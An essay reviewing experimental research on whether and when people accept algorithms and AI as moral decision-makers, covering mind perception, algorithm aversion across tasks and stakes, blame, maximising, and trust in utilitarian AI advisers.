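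Finally, the machines were "statistics-based" computer systems with names like CompNet, and most participants had probably never used anything similar. People now talk to chatbots about personal problems, and this familiarity may affect their attitudes. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports that, for nearly all of the 100 uses of AI it covers, people with more experience of that kind of AI found it more acceptable. The typical correlation was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations. This could be because familiarity makes people more accepting or because people who already accept a technology use it more.

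### Testing the account on newer machines

If people object because machines lack minds, they should be more willing to leave moral decisions to machines that seem to have more of a mind. Chatbots might be an example, but studies differ on how much mind people attribute to them. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* cites one study in which people judged language models to have about as much emotional capacity as a rock, and another suggesting that most people may attribute real mental states, or even consciousness, to AI.

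How much mind people see in an AI can also change quickly. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher for agency than for experience, and both ratings rose after they saw its responses to three short prompts. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that people see less mind in AI than in living things, but how much they see depends on the AI's role and the context.

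A friendly manner doesn't seem to be enough to make people think a chatbot has moral feelings. Dolan's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao in which 447 people in China talked to a chatbot about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was either warm, expressing care and using emojis, or formal and efficient. It then gave its view on a moral dilemma. Warmth alone did not lead people to see more moral emotion in the chatbot, nor did a competent style alone lead them to see more moral agency.

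When nobody's life was at risk, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. In life-and-death cases, they saw more agency and more emotion in the formal one, particularly when it recommended harming one person to save several. HealthComp's decision could have killed a child, so an emotional voice might have been the wrong choice for it.

Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people for *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* and found that those who saw more agency in language models also thought them more capable of moral judgement. This fits the missing-mind account, but it is another correlation, and the analysis left out experience. People who thought the models more intelligent or likeable also considered them more morally capable, without seeing significantly more agency in them.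 A language model may therefore seem somewhat more morally capable just because it seems intelligent or likeable.

People don't always trust an AI more when they see more mind in it. Hüholt also compared responses to ChatGPT on human-like and computer-like tasks, and found that people saw more mind in it during the human-like tasks but trusted it less. They may have trusted it less because they thought it was worse at those tasks, rather than because they saw more mind in it.

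The most careful randomised test used written descriptions instead of a chatbot. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, asked people in the UK to judge the actions of "Alice", and analysed 625 sets of answers. Some participants read that Alice was human, and the rest read that she was one of four machines, which differed in whether they could plan and act and whether they could feel. In one case Alice gave women smaller pay rises than equally good male colleagues, and in another she unknowingly dug up a grave. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was.

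People judged the human more by intention and the machines more by harm. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that, for an action of typical harmfulness, a change from completely unintended to fully intentional raised perceived wrongness by 0.46 for the human, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for machines with low agency and 0.35 for machines with high agency. Describing a machine as able to plan and act therefore closed about half the gap between low-agency machines and the human, while describing it as able to feel had no reliable effect.

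This is good evidence that perceived agency changes how people judge a machine's actions. It is only indirect evidence about what people think machines should be allowed to do, because participants judged what Alice had done, not whether she should have had the job. Liew and colleagues measured perceived moral ability, and Zhang and Zhao measured trust and impressions of the chatbot's mind. None of these researchers directly tested Bigman and Gray's explanation, which would require changing how much mind people see in a language model and then asking them whether it should be allowed to make a moral decision.

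### Less permission, but also less blame

A machine's apparent lack of mind may also protect it from blame. Hu and colleagues compared people's reactions to discrimination by AI and by humans. When the discrimination was based on education, the average strength of people's moral reactions was 4.14 for an AI and 5.05 for a human, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Discrimination based on age and gender produced similar gaps. An earlier version of the paper, *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* (2025), attributes the weaker reactions to people seeing less agency and experience in AI.

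Some experimental evidence supports this. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports a study of about 100 people in which the researchers raised how much mind participants saw in an AI from 2.14 to 2.98. Those participants held the AI more responsible for a wrong and its company less responsible. Both effects were small and only just significant, on a test for a change in one direction only.

A machine's lack of mind can even make people prefer it. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* that people preferred AI to humans for enforcing moral rules that somebody else had set, because they thought AI had no ulterior motives.

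These findings fit together if people see a machine as a tool that can apply a rule without favouritism but has neither the standing to make a moral decision nor the capacity to deserve blame for one. Hu and colleagues warn that this creates a temptation for organisations to hand decisions to algorithms. A company may face less anger when an algorithm discriminates than when a manager does, even though the people it turns away are no better off.

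## Is the aversion stronger in moral decisions, and when does it reverse?

People reject algorithms more often for serious decisions than for trivial ones, but morality may not be the reason. In experiments that varied how morally controversial a decision was, the controversy had no consistent effect. People preferred a machine to a human for a moral task in several recent experiments.

Bigman and Gray studied only moral decisions. A comparison with non-moral decisions has to separate the effect of morality from the effects of stakes (how much harm a bad result would do) and subjectivity (how far the answer depends on opinion rather than fact). Reading a hospital scan has high stakes but a correct answer. Matching couples is subjective, but a bad match usually does little harm. Dividing a small bonus fairly between two colleagues is a moral decision with low stakes.

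### Delegating a task that affects someone else

In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) tested whether people would let a machine do a task that affected a third person. Participants were reluctant, and observers took a fairly critical view of those who delegated the task to a machine. Neither the machine's perceived usefulness nor trust in it explained this pattern, and a survey after the experiment gave no support to the other explanations they considered. Gogoll and Uhl suggest that people may object to the use of machines in moral matters as such. They reached this conclusion by elimination, so an explanation they did not test could still account for the results.

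*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), a later experiment, did not find the same reluctance. Participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether another person's payment would depend on their own performance or on an agent's. The agent was another player for some participants and an algorithm for others. Both groups delegated about equally often, and their choices seemed to depend on which option would earn more for the person affected. People evidently do not avoid a machine just because the outcome affects someone else.

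### Six services with the same odds

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) compared grave and trivial services directly. It used the imaginary business described earlier, with a 70% success rate for the algorithm, 60% for human experts and €4 for each success. Each of the 143 students at a German university ran a business offering one of six services. They rated from 0 to 10 how serious the consequences could be, then chose between the algorithm and the experts.

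| Service | Average rating of seriousness | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 48% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 55% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.9 | 39% |
| Matching couples | 6.3 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 24% |

For the three most serious services, 49% of students chose the experts, compared with 29% for the other three. Each extra point of seriousness was associated with a 3.9 percentage point drop in the chance of choosing the algorithm (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3).

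This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the students knew the odds and gave up money by choosing the experts. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite result because they thought people would think harder when more was at stake. They call it a tragedy that people reject the better option most often where failure does the most damage. In 100 scans, choosing human experts would mean 40 failures instead of 30.

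Subjectivity does not explain this pattern well. Matching couples is probably the most subjective of the six services, yet 75% of students chose the algorithm for it. Filiz and colleagues separated the services that need human skills such as empathy from those that don't, and 61% chose the algorithm in both groups.

Stakes and morality are much harder to separate here. A missed tumour, a car crash and a wrongful conviction can all take away someone's life or freedom, so the three gravest services are also the three that most clearly raise moral questions. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that weather forecasting already relies heavily on computers, while driverless cars are less established, so some students may have doubted the stated success rates. Each service had only 22 to 25 students, and the danger was imaginary, with students losing the same €4 for a misread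 scan as for a bad recipe.

A cleaner test would vary how serious the stakes are within a single service, for example by comparing scans for a deadly disease with scans for a mild one. Filiz and colleagues describe an experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova that came closer. It varied how much an algorithm's mistake, such as wrongly refusing someone a loan or a job, mattered to the person affected. This made no difference to how averse people were to the algorithm.

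### Tasks that depend on opinion

The best-known evidence that subjectivity matters comes from *Task-dependent algorithm aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019), which found that people's distrust of algorithms varied with the task and that they saw algorithms as less effective than humans at tasks that require subjective judgement. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) reviews related work and gives detecting humour and planning weddings as examples of tasks for which people trust algorithms less.

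If subjectivity causes the aversion, moral decisions are just one kind of subjective task. People might then object to a computer that grants parole for much the same reason they would object to one that chooses jokes.

The students who trusted an algorithm with matchmaking seem to contradict this, but they knew that the algorithm succeeded more often, and they had money at stake. According to Filiz and colleagues, neither was true of participants in the study by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann. Subjectivity may therefore matter mainly because it leads people to expect poor results from an algorithm. If so, telling them the algorithm's success rate would remove much of the effect of subjectivity.

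### Controversial and ordinary investments

Niszczota and Kaszás (2020), in *Robo-investment aversion*, came closer to isolating the effect of morality by keeping the task the same and changing only the companies involved. Across five studies, 3,828 people considered investments in morally controversial industries, such as tobacco, or in ordinary ones.

In the first three studies, participants rated how permissible it was for a human fund manager or an algorithm to choose which companies to exclude from a portfolio or, in the third study, invest in more heavily. The questions came from Bigman and Gray. In the last two studies, participants chose either a group of people who knew about investing or a neural network to predict share prices. Three of the five studies compared the two types of company.

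| Study | Measure | Controversial companies | Ordinary companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (1,231 people) | Human's lead in permissibility, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Fourth (705 people) | Share who chose the algorithm | 48% | 57% |
| Fifth (743 people) | Share who chose the algorithm | 43% | 42% |

Moral controversy reduced the aversion in the second study, increased it in the fourth and made no difference in the fifth. When Niszczota and Kaszás combined the fourth and fifth studies, they found no significant difference between the two types of company.

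The researchers did not expect the result of the second study. They suggest that the "ordinary" decision may have been the harder moral task, because an algorithm can easily follow a rule to exclude every tobacco company, but finding the bad companies in a respectable industry takes more moral judgement. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Still, the study shows that people can object to an algorithm just as strongly when the decision is not obviously controversial.

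The fourth study found no general aversion, with 52% of participants choosing the algorithm. It was also the only one that paid people for choosing well, doubling their fee if they picked the more accurate forecaster. Niszczota and Kaszás suspected that many participants expected the algorithm to be better. In the fifth study, they told people that the humans and the algorithm had performed about equally well, and 57% then chose the humans. That study offered no bonus, so the missing incentive could also have contributed to the shift. Even so, beliefs about performance probably influenced people's choices more than morality did.

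### How a small average fits with large effects

Two 2025 meta-analyses combine far more evidence. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combines 440 effect sizes from experiments with 76,142 people and finds a small average aversion to AI (Cohen's d = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person rating an AI would give a higher score than a random person rating a human about 44% of the time. For the largest gap that Bigman and Gray found, about 1.6 standard deviations, the figure would be 13%.

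Both results can be right, because an average can combine effects of very different sizes. Suppose four experiments find a preference for AI (0.3), four find an aversion (−0.3), and two about life-and-death decisions find a stronger aversion (−1.05). The average is −0.21, although none of the experiments found an effect of that size.

Zehnle and colleagues found large differences between types of AI and between settings. People responded most negatively to robots, and less negatively to AI assistants and algorithms. They were also more negative about AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. Many decisions in transport and public safety can kill people, but these settings differ from business and management in many other ways too, so the risk of death may not explain the difference.

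Research methods also account for part of the measured aversion. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic experiments. Bigman and Gray's participants read short stories about imaginary computers, so the method may explain some of the large gaps in their ratings.

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why people's preferences vary so much. They argue that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment, and that they otherwise prefer a human.

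MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, an article about the research, gives examples. People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films because they want someone to consider their own case or tastes, even though AI does both at least as well as people.

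To test the theory, Qin and colleagues had coders rate each task on how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment the task needed. The table shows the results with the tasks split at the median of each rating. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI. The last column gives the range expected to contain the results of 80% of new studies.

| Perceived AI capability | Need for personal treatment | Average d | Expected range for new studies |
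|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| Higher | Higher | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Lower | Higher | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Lower | Lower | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

The averages fit the theory, since people preferred AI in only one of the four groups. But the ranges are very wide. In the last group, a new study could find a stronger aversion than Bigman and Gray found in any of their studies, or a moderate preference for AI. Capability and personal treatment therefore leave much of the variation unexplained.

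Qin and colleagues did not test morality or stakes. Their theory could still explain some of the aversion to algorithms in moral decisions, even though it does not include morality. A parole board, for instance, has to consider one prisoner's history and remorse, which many people would call personal treatment.

Their results also count against a simple explanation based on emotion. When coders rated AI as more capable, the average was 0.18 for emotional tasks and 0.07 for unemotional ones. When they rated it as less capable, the averages were −0.50 and −0.53. Once capability was taken into account, the emotional nature of a task made almost no difference. All these comparisons are limited because the capability ratings came from coders, whose views may have differed from the original participants'.

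### Is the aversion fading?

According to Zehnle and colleagues, experiments from two decades show that people's responses to AI have become less negative and that average aversion in the most recent years is close to zero. The change is clearest in judgements of AI's performance and competence.

This doesn't mean that people now accept machines as moral decision-makers, since they can think a program is competent without thinking it has the right to decide. Researchers may also have started studying different tasks, such as writing and office work, which would change the average even if nobody changed their mind.

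Familiarity may be part of the reason for the trend. In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) asked people whether humans or computers should make 18 kinds of decision, including criminal sentencing. In two surveys of about 100 people each, they also asked how much participants had heard about or experienced computers doing each task. In the first survey, people who were more familiar with computers making a decision were more willing to let them make it, for 16 of the 18 decisions. In the second, this was true for only seven. Personality, empathy and political views did not consistently predict people's preferences.

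To find out whether familiarity causes acceptance, Kramer and colleagues had 177 people read a short article about kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Afterwards, participants' views on who should run such an exchange had moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. Their views on other decisions moved much less, so the article probably didn't just make people more favourable to computers in general. However, every participant read some version of the article, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

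A final experiment with 154 people suggests how familiarity affects trust. When participants imagined hearing from a trusted authority that computers already ran kidney exchanges, they moved 0.78 points towards computers. When they also imagined hearing that nobody yet had enough data to say whether computers did better than humans, they moved 0.29 points towards humans. People seem to treat the use of a system as a sign that it works until someone points out that the evidence is missing, so this kind of familiarity can increase trust without giving them a better reason for it.

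### Choosing an algorithm to divide the money

In some experiments the aversion disappears or reverses. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, gave people a real decision about fairness. Participants earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle, and the researchers then paired them. Each member chose whether an algorithm or an anonymous person would redistribute the pair's tokens. The person had nothing to gain and was told to decide fairly. The algorithm followed patterns in several hundred people's answers about what they considered fair.

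This decision is moral and subjective, because people disagree about whether luck, effort and talent deserve the same reward. The stakes were low, with average earnings of €8.72. The 192 participants each made six choices and chose the algorithm 63% of the time.

Chugunova and Luhan expected people to prefer the algorithm only when the human might be biased. In one version of the experiment, they revealed which of two paintings each participant and the human decider liked better, since people sometimes favour those who share their taste. The proportion of participants who chose the algorithm barely changed, at 64%. Even participants who shared the decider's taste, and could have hoped for favouritism, mostly chose the algorithm.

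This test does not rule out a role for bias, because a shared taste in paintings is a weak reason to expect it. Some participants may also have chosen the algorithm because it represented hundreds of people's views, somewhat like a vote, while the human was a single stranger. Chugunova and Luhan found that people who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm, which is slight evidence against the idea that participants feared one person's odd opinions.

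Once participants saw the results, they were slightly more satisfied with the human's decisions, even after the researchers controlled for how the tokens were divided. People were most bothered by divisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness, which made up 13% of the algorithm's decisions and 3% of the human ones. People can therefore prefer an algorithm before seeing its decisions and still be less satisfied with them afterward.

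### Handing over an awkward choice

The donation experiments described earlier, in which people delegated more often to an AI than to another person, are a second reversal. In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), participants could keep the default donation of $5 for a mosquito net for one child, switch to a $7 donation for vitamin A for seven children, or delegate the decision. In one condition they could delegate to an AI, and in the other to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn the result, and the researchers carried out one in ten of the decisions.

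People preferred the AI as a delegate both when choosing which donation to make and when choosing which to destroy. They also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. The researchers had told them nothing about how the AI would decide or how good it was.

Hüholt and Szech conclude that people adjusted their beliefs to justify getting rid of an uncomfortable responsibility. If they are right, this reversal shows that people can persuade themselves to trust a system when it suits them, and is not evidence that they have become better informed about AI.

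### Enforcing rules that someone else has made

In Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments on moral compliance, the AI had a narrower role. Participants read about a company that wanted to follow ethical standards, for example on the treatment of workers, even though it could make more money by ignoring them. Either an AI or a company executive checked that the company followed the standards.

Nyilasy and colleagues found that people were more willing to buy the company's shoes when the AI rather than a human did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). The gap was larger for a bank, where a combined rating of approval and willingness to become a customer was 5.24 with the AI and 4.21 with the human. Participants also suspected the bank's AI of fewer ulterior motives than the human (3.02 against 4.36).

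In another study, 601 people considered the shoe company again, and some of them read that the AI or human in charge had previously put profit before ethics. This reduced willingness to buy by about 1.3 points in both cases, so willingness remained roughly 0.3 points higher for the AI. If suspicion of humans explained the preference for the AI, the preference should have disappeared. One possible reason it didn't is that people still attributed fewer ulterior motives to the AI than to the human with the same bad record.

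The last study compared enforcing rules with making them. The 302 participants judged whether an AI called Evalu8 or a human called Everett would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). When the job was to apply existing standards, the average was 46.9, which is too close to 50 to show a preference. When the job was to decide what the standards should be, the average was 34.5, a clear preference for the human. When asked why, 35% of the first group mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the second. People in the second group more often said that moral questions need human feeling and judgement.

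Unlike in the earlier studies, people here did not prefer the AI, even for enforcing rules. This may be because Everett was not an executive, as the humans in those studies were. People also compared the two deciders side by side instead of reading about only one, which could have changed their answers.

### Reversals in different countries

National attitudes to technology do not seem to explain the reversals, since the task evidently matters a great deal even within one country. German students mostly chose the algorithm to divide their tokens, but German students also rejected the better algorithm about half the time for scans, driving and criminal cases.

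The shoe study recruited US residents, and a similar study used students in Australia. The AI led by 0.35 points in the first and by 0.38 to 0.50 in the second, depending on the product. This is some evidence that the preference for AI as an enforcer of rules is not limited to one country, although both countries are rich and English-speaking. A proper comparison would give the same task to people in countries with very different experiences of AI, and none of these experiments did that.

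### Who the human is

In the three reversals, one algorithm applied other people's views of fairness, one AI enforced fixed rules, and the AI in the donation experiments was free to choose. In all three, the human alternative was unimpressive: an anonymous stranger, another participant, or an executive with a reason to cheat. In Bigman and Gray's studies, by contrast, the human was usually a doctor, a colonel or a panel of experts, whose training or position gave them some claim to decide.

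People may therefore consider who would otherwise make the decision, as well as whether a machine should. This would also explain why the preference for an AI enforcer faded when Everett replaced the executive. But none of the experiments varied only the quality of the human, so it remains a hypothesis. A direct test could offer the same algorithm as an alternative to a respected judge, an ordinary stranger and an official with a record of taking bribes.

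People do not always prefer a machine when a human might be biased. Mok and colleagues showed participants profiles of loan applicants and predictions about whether each would repay. They told some participants that the predictions came from a statistical model and told others that the same predictions came from a human analyst. People judged the model less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret, and the difference appeared as soon as they saw one mistake. The difference grew when the mistakes were biased against women. Participants rated a biased human about the same as an unbiased model.

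A machine's reputation for impartiality may be easily lost. People who choose an algorithm because they think it has no motives may judge it especially harshly if it turns out to be unfair. A lack of motives also doesn't prove that an algorithm is fair, since a program can learn to discriminate from biased records.

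## Is it the way algorithms decide that people object to?

People do seem to object partly to how algorithms decide, and not to machines as such. In a small experiment with real money, people preferred a human decider who was free to depart from a rule, but had no clear preference when departing from it would cost the human all their pay. In a larger experiment, people became warier of a human employee if the employer had trained that employee to maximise measurable outcomes. But no single complaint about how algorithms decide fits all the evidence.

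Suppose a health insurer's program rejects a patient's claim for an expensive drug. The patient might complain that the program only adds up costs and benefits, that it can't make an exception, or that it treats her as an average patient. She could make any of these complaints about a human official too. The insurer might be able to address them by changing the program, but it could do much less about a complaint that the program has no mind.

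### Seven decisions at a health insurer

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, argue that people object to algorithms in moral decisions because they expect algorithms to maximise. Maximising means picking a measurable outcome in advance and then choosing the option that seems likely, based on the data, to produce the most of it.

If the insurer had £100,000 to spend, it could either buy the patient's drug, which would give her two more years of life, or pay for screening that would give 40 other people an extra month and a half each, five years in total. An algorithm that maximises years of life would choose the screening, even if the insurer had promised the patient her drug, unless someone had programmed it to count a broken promise as a harm.

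Dietvorst and Bartels see two problems with deciding moral questions by maximising an outcome. People disagree about which outcome matters most, and their own priorities often change from case to case. Maximising may also break moral rules that people want followed whatever the consequences.

To check that people expect algorithms to maximise, the researchers asked 707 people each about one of seven decisions that a health insurer makes. Participants rated how likely a human employee and an algorithm were to make the decision by maximising, for example by considering data alone. On a five-point scale, the algorithm's average rating was 0.83 points higher than the human's, and the gap was similar for all seven decisions.

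Next, 706 other people read that the insurer was considering replacing its employee with an algorithm for one of these decisions. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the decision involved their moral values, how acceptable it would be to make the decision by maximising, and how likely they would be to switch insurers.

| Decision | Moral relevance | Acceptability of maximising | Likelihood of switching |
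|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to cover a prescribed medicine | 3.63 | 2.48 | 3.38 |
| How much to charge | 3.02 | 3.05 | 2.57 |
| Which doctors to recommend | 2.87 | 2.84 | 2.68 |
| Who qualifies for a plan | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| When to ask about renewal | 2.27 | 3.19 | 1.86 |
| Who receives advertisements | 2.26 | 3.43 | 1.81 |
| Which agent a customer gets | 2.22 | 3.12 | 2.11 |

People were more likely to leave over decisions they considered more of a moral matter (a correlation of 0.93 across the seven decisions) and less suitable for maximising (−0.96). However, nobody in this study read about a new human decider. Customers who don't care how the insurer targets its advertising may be wary of any change in how it decides about medicines, whether the new decider is an algorithm or a person.

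Two further studies, with 201 and 405 people, dealt with this problem by offering a choice between a person and an algorithm that were described as equally accurate. The decisions were about which of two groups should get something first, from shop coupons to a helicopter rescue in a flood. Participants rated their preference from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm). In the larger study, the average was 4.51 for the decision people considered least morally relevant and 3.18 for the one they considered most morally relevant. Moral relevance still predicted preferences after Dietvorst and Bartels accounted for how important people thought each decision was.

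This is some of the best evidence that morality matters separately from stakes, but the researchers measured how moral each decision seemed rather than varying it. They report that they tried to vary it alone and failed, because their attempts either didn't change how moral the decision seemed or changed other things as well. When Niszczota and Kaszás kept an investment task the same and changed only the companies, moral controversy had no consistent effect. It is therefore unclear whether morality itself strengthens the aversion.

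### Training a human to maximise

The final study by Dietvorst and Bartels tested their explanation more directly. They told 1,605 people that the employee who decided which medicines to cover had been promoted, and that a new employee or an algorithm would take over. Half the participants also read that the insurer would train the replacement to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes", weighing only measurable costs and benefits. The table shows how likely the 1,500 people who passed a comprehension check were to switch insurers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

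| New decider | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training raised the average by 0.56 points for the human but by only 0.17 for the algorithm, as we would expect if people already assume that algorithms maximise. This narrowed the gap between them from 0.81 points to 0.42. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the training must have caused this change. On these figures, an expectation that algorithms maximise could account for about half of people's extra wariness of the algorithm.

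Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that the other half may remain because people think a trained employee would still consider moral rules. It could equally come from a separate objection to algorithms.

The description also left out what the insurer would maximise. Many participants may have suspected profit, and so may have objected to putting profit before patients rather than to maximising itself. A fairer test would specify that the decision-maker maximises patients' years of healthy life. It would also include a decision with little moral content, such as one about advertising, to find out whether people still object to training a human to maximise.

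### Advice to sacrifice one person

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, counting everyone equally. According to rule-based (or deontological) theories, some acts are wrong even when they would do more good.

In one well-known dilemma, people are hiding in a cellar from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry. If the soldiers hear it, they will kill everyone. A utilitarian adviser would recommend smothering the baby because one death is better than many. A rule-based adviser would advise against it because killing is wrong even if it saves others.

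Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, used dilemmas like this in four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first, 1,008 participants read one utilitarian and one rule-based recommendation, from either human experts or AI advisers. Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human experts, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and put more blame on anyone who followed AI advice.

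Participants also distrusted utilitarian advisers, human or AI, when the death was the means of saving the others, as it is in the cellar. They trusted utilitarian advisers more when the death was a side effect, such as when someone diverts poisonous gas away from six patients and into a room with one soldier. Much of this difference arose because people trust advisers who agree with them. After Myers and Everett accounted for agreement, participants trusted utilitarian advisers slightly less in both kinds of dilemma.

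The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about helping. In one, a woman must choose between spending a week rebuilding houses as a volunteer and spending it with her mother, who is lonely and housebound after an operation. Participants again trusted the utilitarian adviser, who recommended the houses, less than the one who recommended the mother. But in these dilemmas, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the adviser. People seem to distrust an adviser more for being willing to kill than for being willing to put strangers before family.

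Participants in the second study also reported how surprised they were by the advice. Their answers suggest that they expected more utilitarian advice from AI and more rule-based advice from humans, which supports Dietvorst and Bartels's claim that people expect algorithms to maximise.

The results give less support to the claim that this expectation explains the aversion. If it did, an AI adviser that said killing is always wrong should have earned about as much trust as a human who said the same. The type of advice did not significantly affect the overall gap in trust between humans and AI in either study.

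One possible reply is that a single piece of advice doesn't change what people expect from an adviser's later advice. Participants who agreed with an adviser were less confident of agreeing again if the adviser was an AI. They may have treated the AI's respect for a moral rule as a fluke.

### Predictable or sensitive to context?

The last two studies tested whether people trust an adviser for being predictable or for responding to what matters in each case. In the larger one, 377 people read that an armed man has planted a bomb in a small company and will stop the explosion only if an employee called James kills a randomly chosen colleague, which would save the five others. The researchers then changed James to Julie in one version, which should make no moral difference, and raised the number of people saved to about 1,000 in another, which might make one.

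Participants compared four advisers without knowing whether any of them was an AI.

| Adviser's answers | How much people trusted the adviser |
|---|---|
| Always against the killing | Most |
| Always in favour of it | In between |
| In favour only when it would save 1,000 | In between |
| In favour only when James became Julie | Least |

The two advisers in the middle did not differ significantly. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because the adviser who always favoured the killing was trusted less than the one who always opposed it, despite being just as consistent. Participants also trusted the adviser who always refused more than the one who took context into account and made an exception for 1,000 lives, even though they agreed with the two about equally.

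Myers and Everett revealed only afterwards that at least one adviser was an AI, and asked participants which it was likely to be. Nearly half (48.5%) picked the adviser who always favoured the killing. A smaller version of the study, with 189 people, had no such adviser, and participants thought the adviser who responded to an irrelevant detail was the most likely to be an AI. People evidently don't have one fixed idea of how an AI goes wrong, and their answers depend on the options they get.

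### Blaming a robot for doing nothing

People can also hold machines to a more utilitarian standard than they do humans. Malle and Scheutz (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, asked people about a runaway train in a coal mine. If a repairman or repair robot does nothing, four miners will die. Switching the train to another track would save them but kill one miner working there.

In earlier work, people blamed the human more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot more for leaving it alone. Malle and Scheutz found this pattern again in three studies. When they added pictures, however, it appeared only for a robot that looked mechanical and not for one that looked like a human, although the written descriptions were the same. The team had also found that the pattern can vanish when the story's wording emphasises the people who might die.

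This seems to contradict the idea that people dislike machines because they maximise, since people here blamed a machine for not maximising. But the studies asked different questions. Dietvorst and Bartels asked how people would react if an insurer put an algorithm in charge, while Malle and Scheutz asked how much blame a robot deserves when it is already at the switch. Someone could think a machine should never have to make such a choice and still expect it to save as many people as possible if it does. People may also find it easier to accept a machine that maximises the number of lives saved than one that maximises whatever an insurer chooses.

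### A shared budget and a hidden rule

In January 2020, researchers invited 90 students to a university laboratory to find out whether people object to algorithms because algorithms lack discretion, a decider's freedom to depart from a rule in a particular case. Thirty students acted as deciders and 60 as workers.

The workers had eight minutes to drag sliders on a screen to their exact midpoints, earning 10 cents for each one they got right. The computer then doubled the earnings of one of two workers, chosen at random, and combined both workers' earnings into a shared budget. If the chosen worker placed 20 sliders correctly and the other placed 5, the budget was (2 × 20 + 5) × 10 cents, or €4.50.

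People can reasonably disagree about how to divide this money. An equal split would give each worker €2.25. If both keep what they earned and share the lucky bonus equally, one gets €3.00 and the other €1.50. If the winner takes all, one gets €4.50 and the other nothing.

The experiment had four steps.

1. Each decider proposed one of six rules for dividing the money, and the computer drew one of the proposals at random. The workers knew how this worked but not which rule had won, or what the six rules were.
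2. Each worker could pay 10 cents to choose who would apply the rule. The computer would apply it unchanged. A human decider would first see what both workers had earned and who had been lucky, and could then replace the rule with any of the other five. The human earned €10 either way. Workers who had no preference could keep their 10 cents.
3. The workers did the slider task.
4. The computer or the human divided the money.

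The rule was hidden from workers, so they could not base their choice of decider on whether the rule suited them. They also had no reason to fear a mysterious or secretly biased algorithm, since a person had proposed the rule and the computer only applied it.

In a second study a month or two later, 58 new workers made the same choice, except that the human would lose the entire €10 by changing the rule.

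| Human decider | Chose the human | Chose the computer | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change the rule | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Would lose all pay by changing it | 14% | 19% | 67% |

When a human decider was free to change the rule, workers preferred the human to an algorithm by three to one. When the human had a strong reason to stick to the rule, most workers did not think the choice was worth 10 cents. They seem to have valued discretion, not just the involvement of a person. The missing-mind account has trouble explaining this result, because a human has just as much of a mind when changing the rule is expensive. But a human in that position is also harder to blame, so the workers may have wanted a person they could hold responsible.

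The samples were small, and all participants were students at a technical university, who may be unusually comfortable with computers. Only 19 workers expressed a preference in the second study, too few to rule out a modest preference for the human. The researchers also ran the two studies at different times with different students, instead of randomly assigning workers to one or the other. The fall from 55% to 14% is so large that chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain it, but the studies need repeating with a larger and more varied sample.

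### What the deciders did with their freedom

The workers paid for deciders to be free to change the rule, but deciders rarely did. Only 5 of the 35 deciders who divided money changed it (4 of 20 in the first study and 1 of 15 in the second), and all five went back to the rule they had proposed at the start. They appear to have wanted to apply their own principle of fairness regardless of who the workers were, rather than make an exception out of sympathy for someone's poor result.

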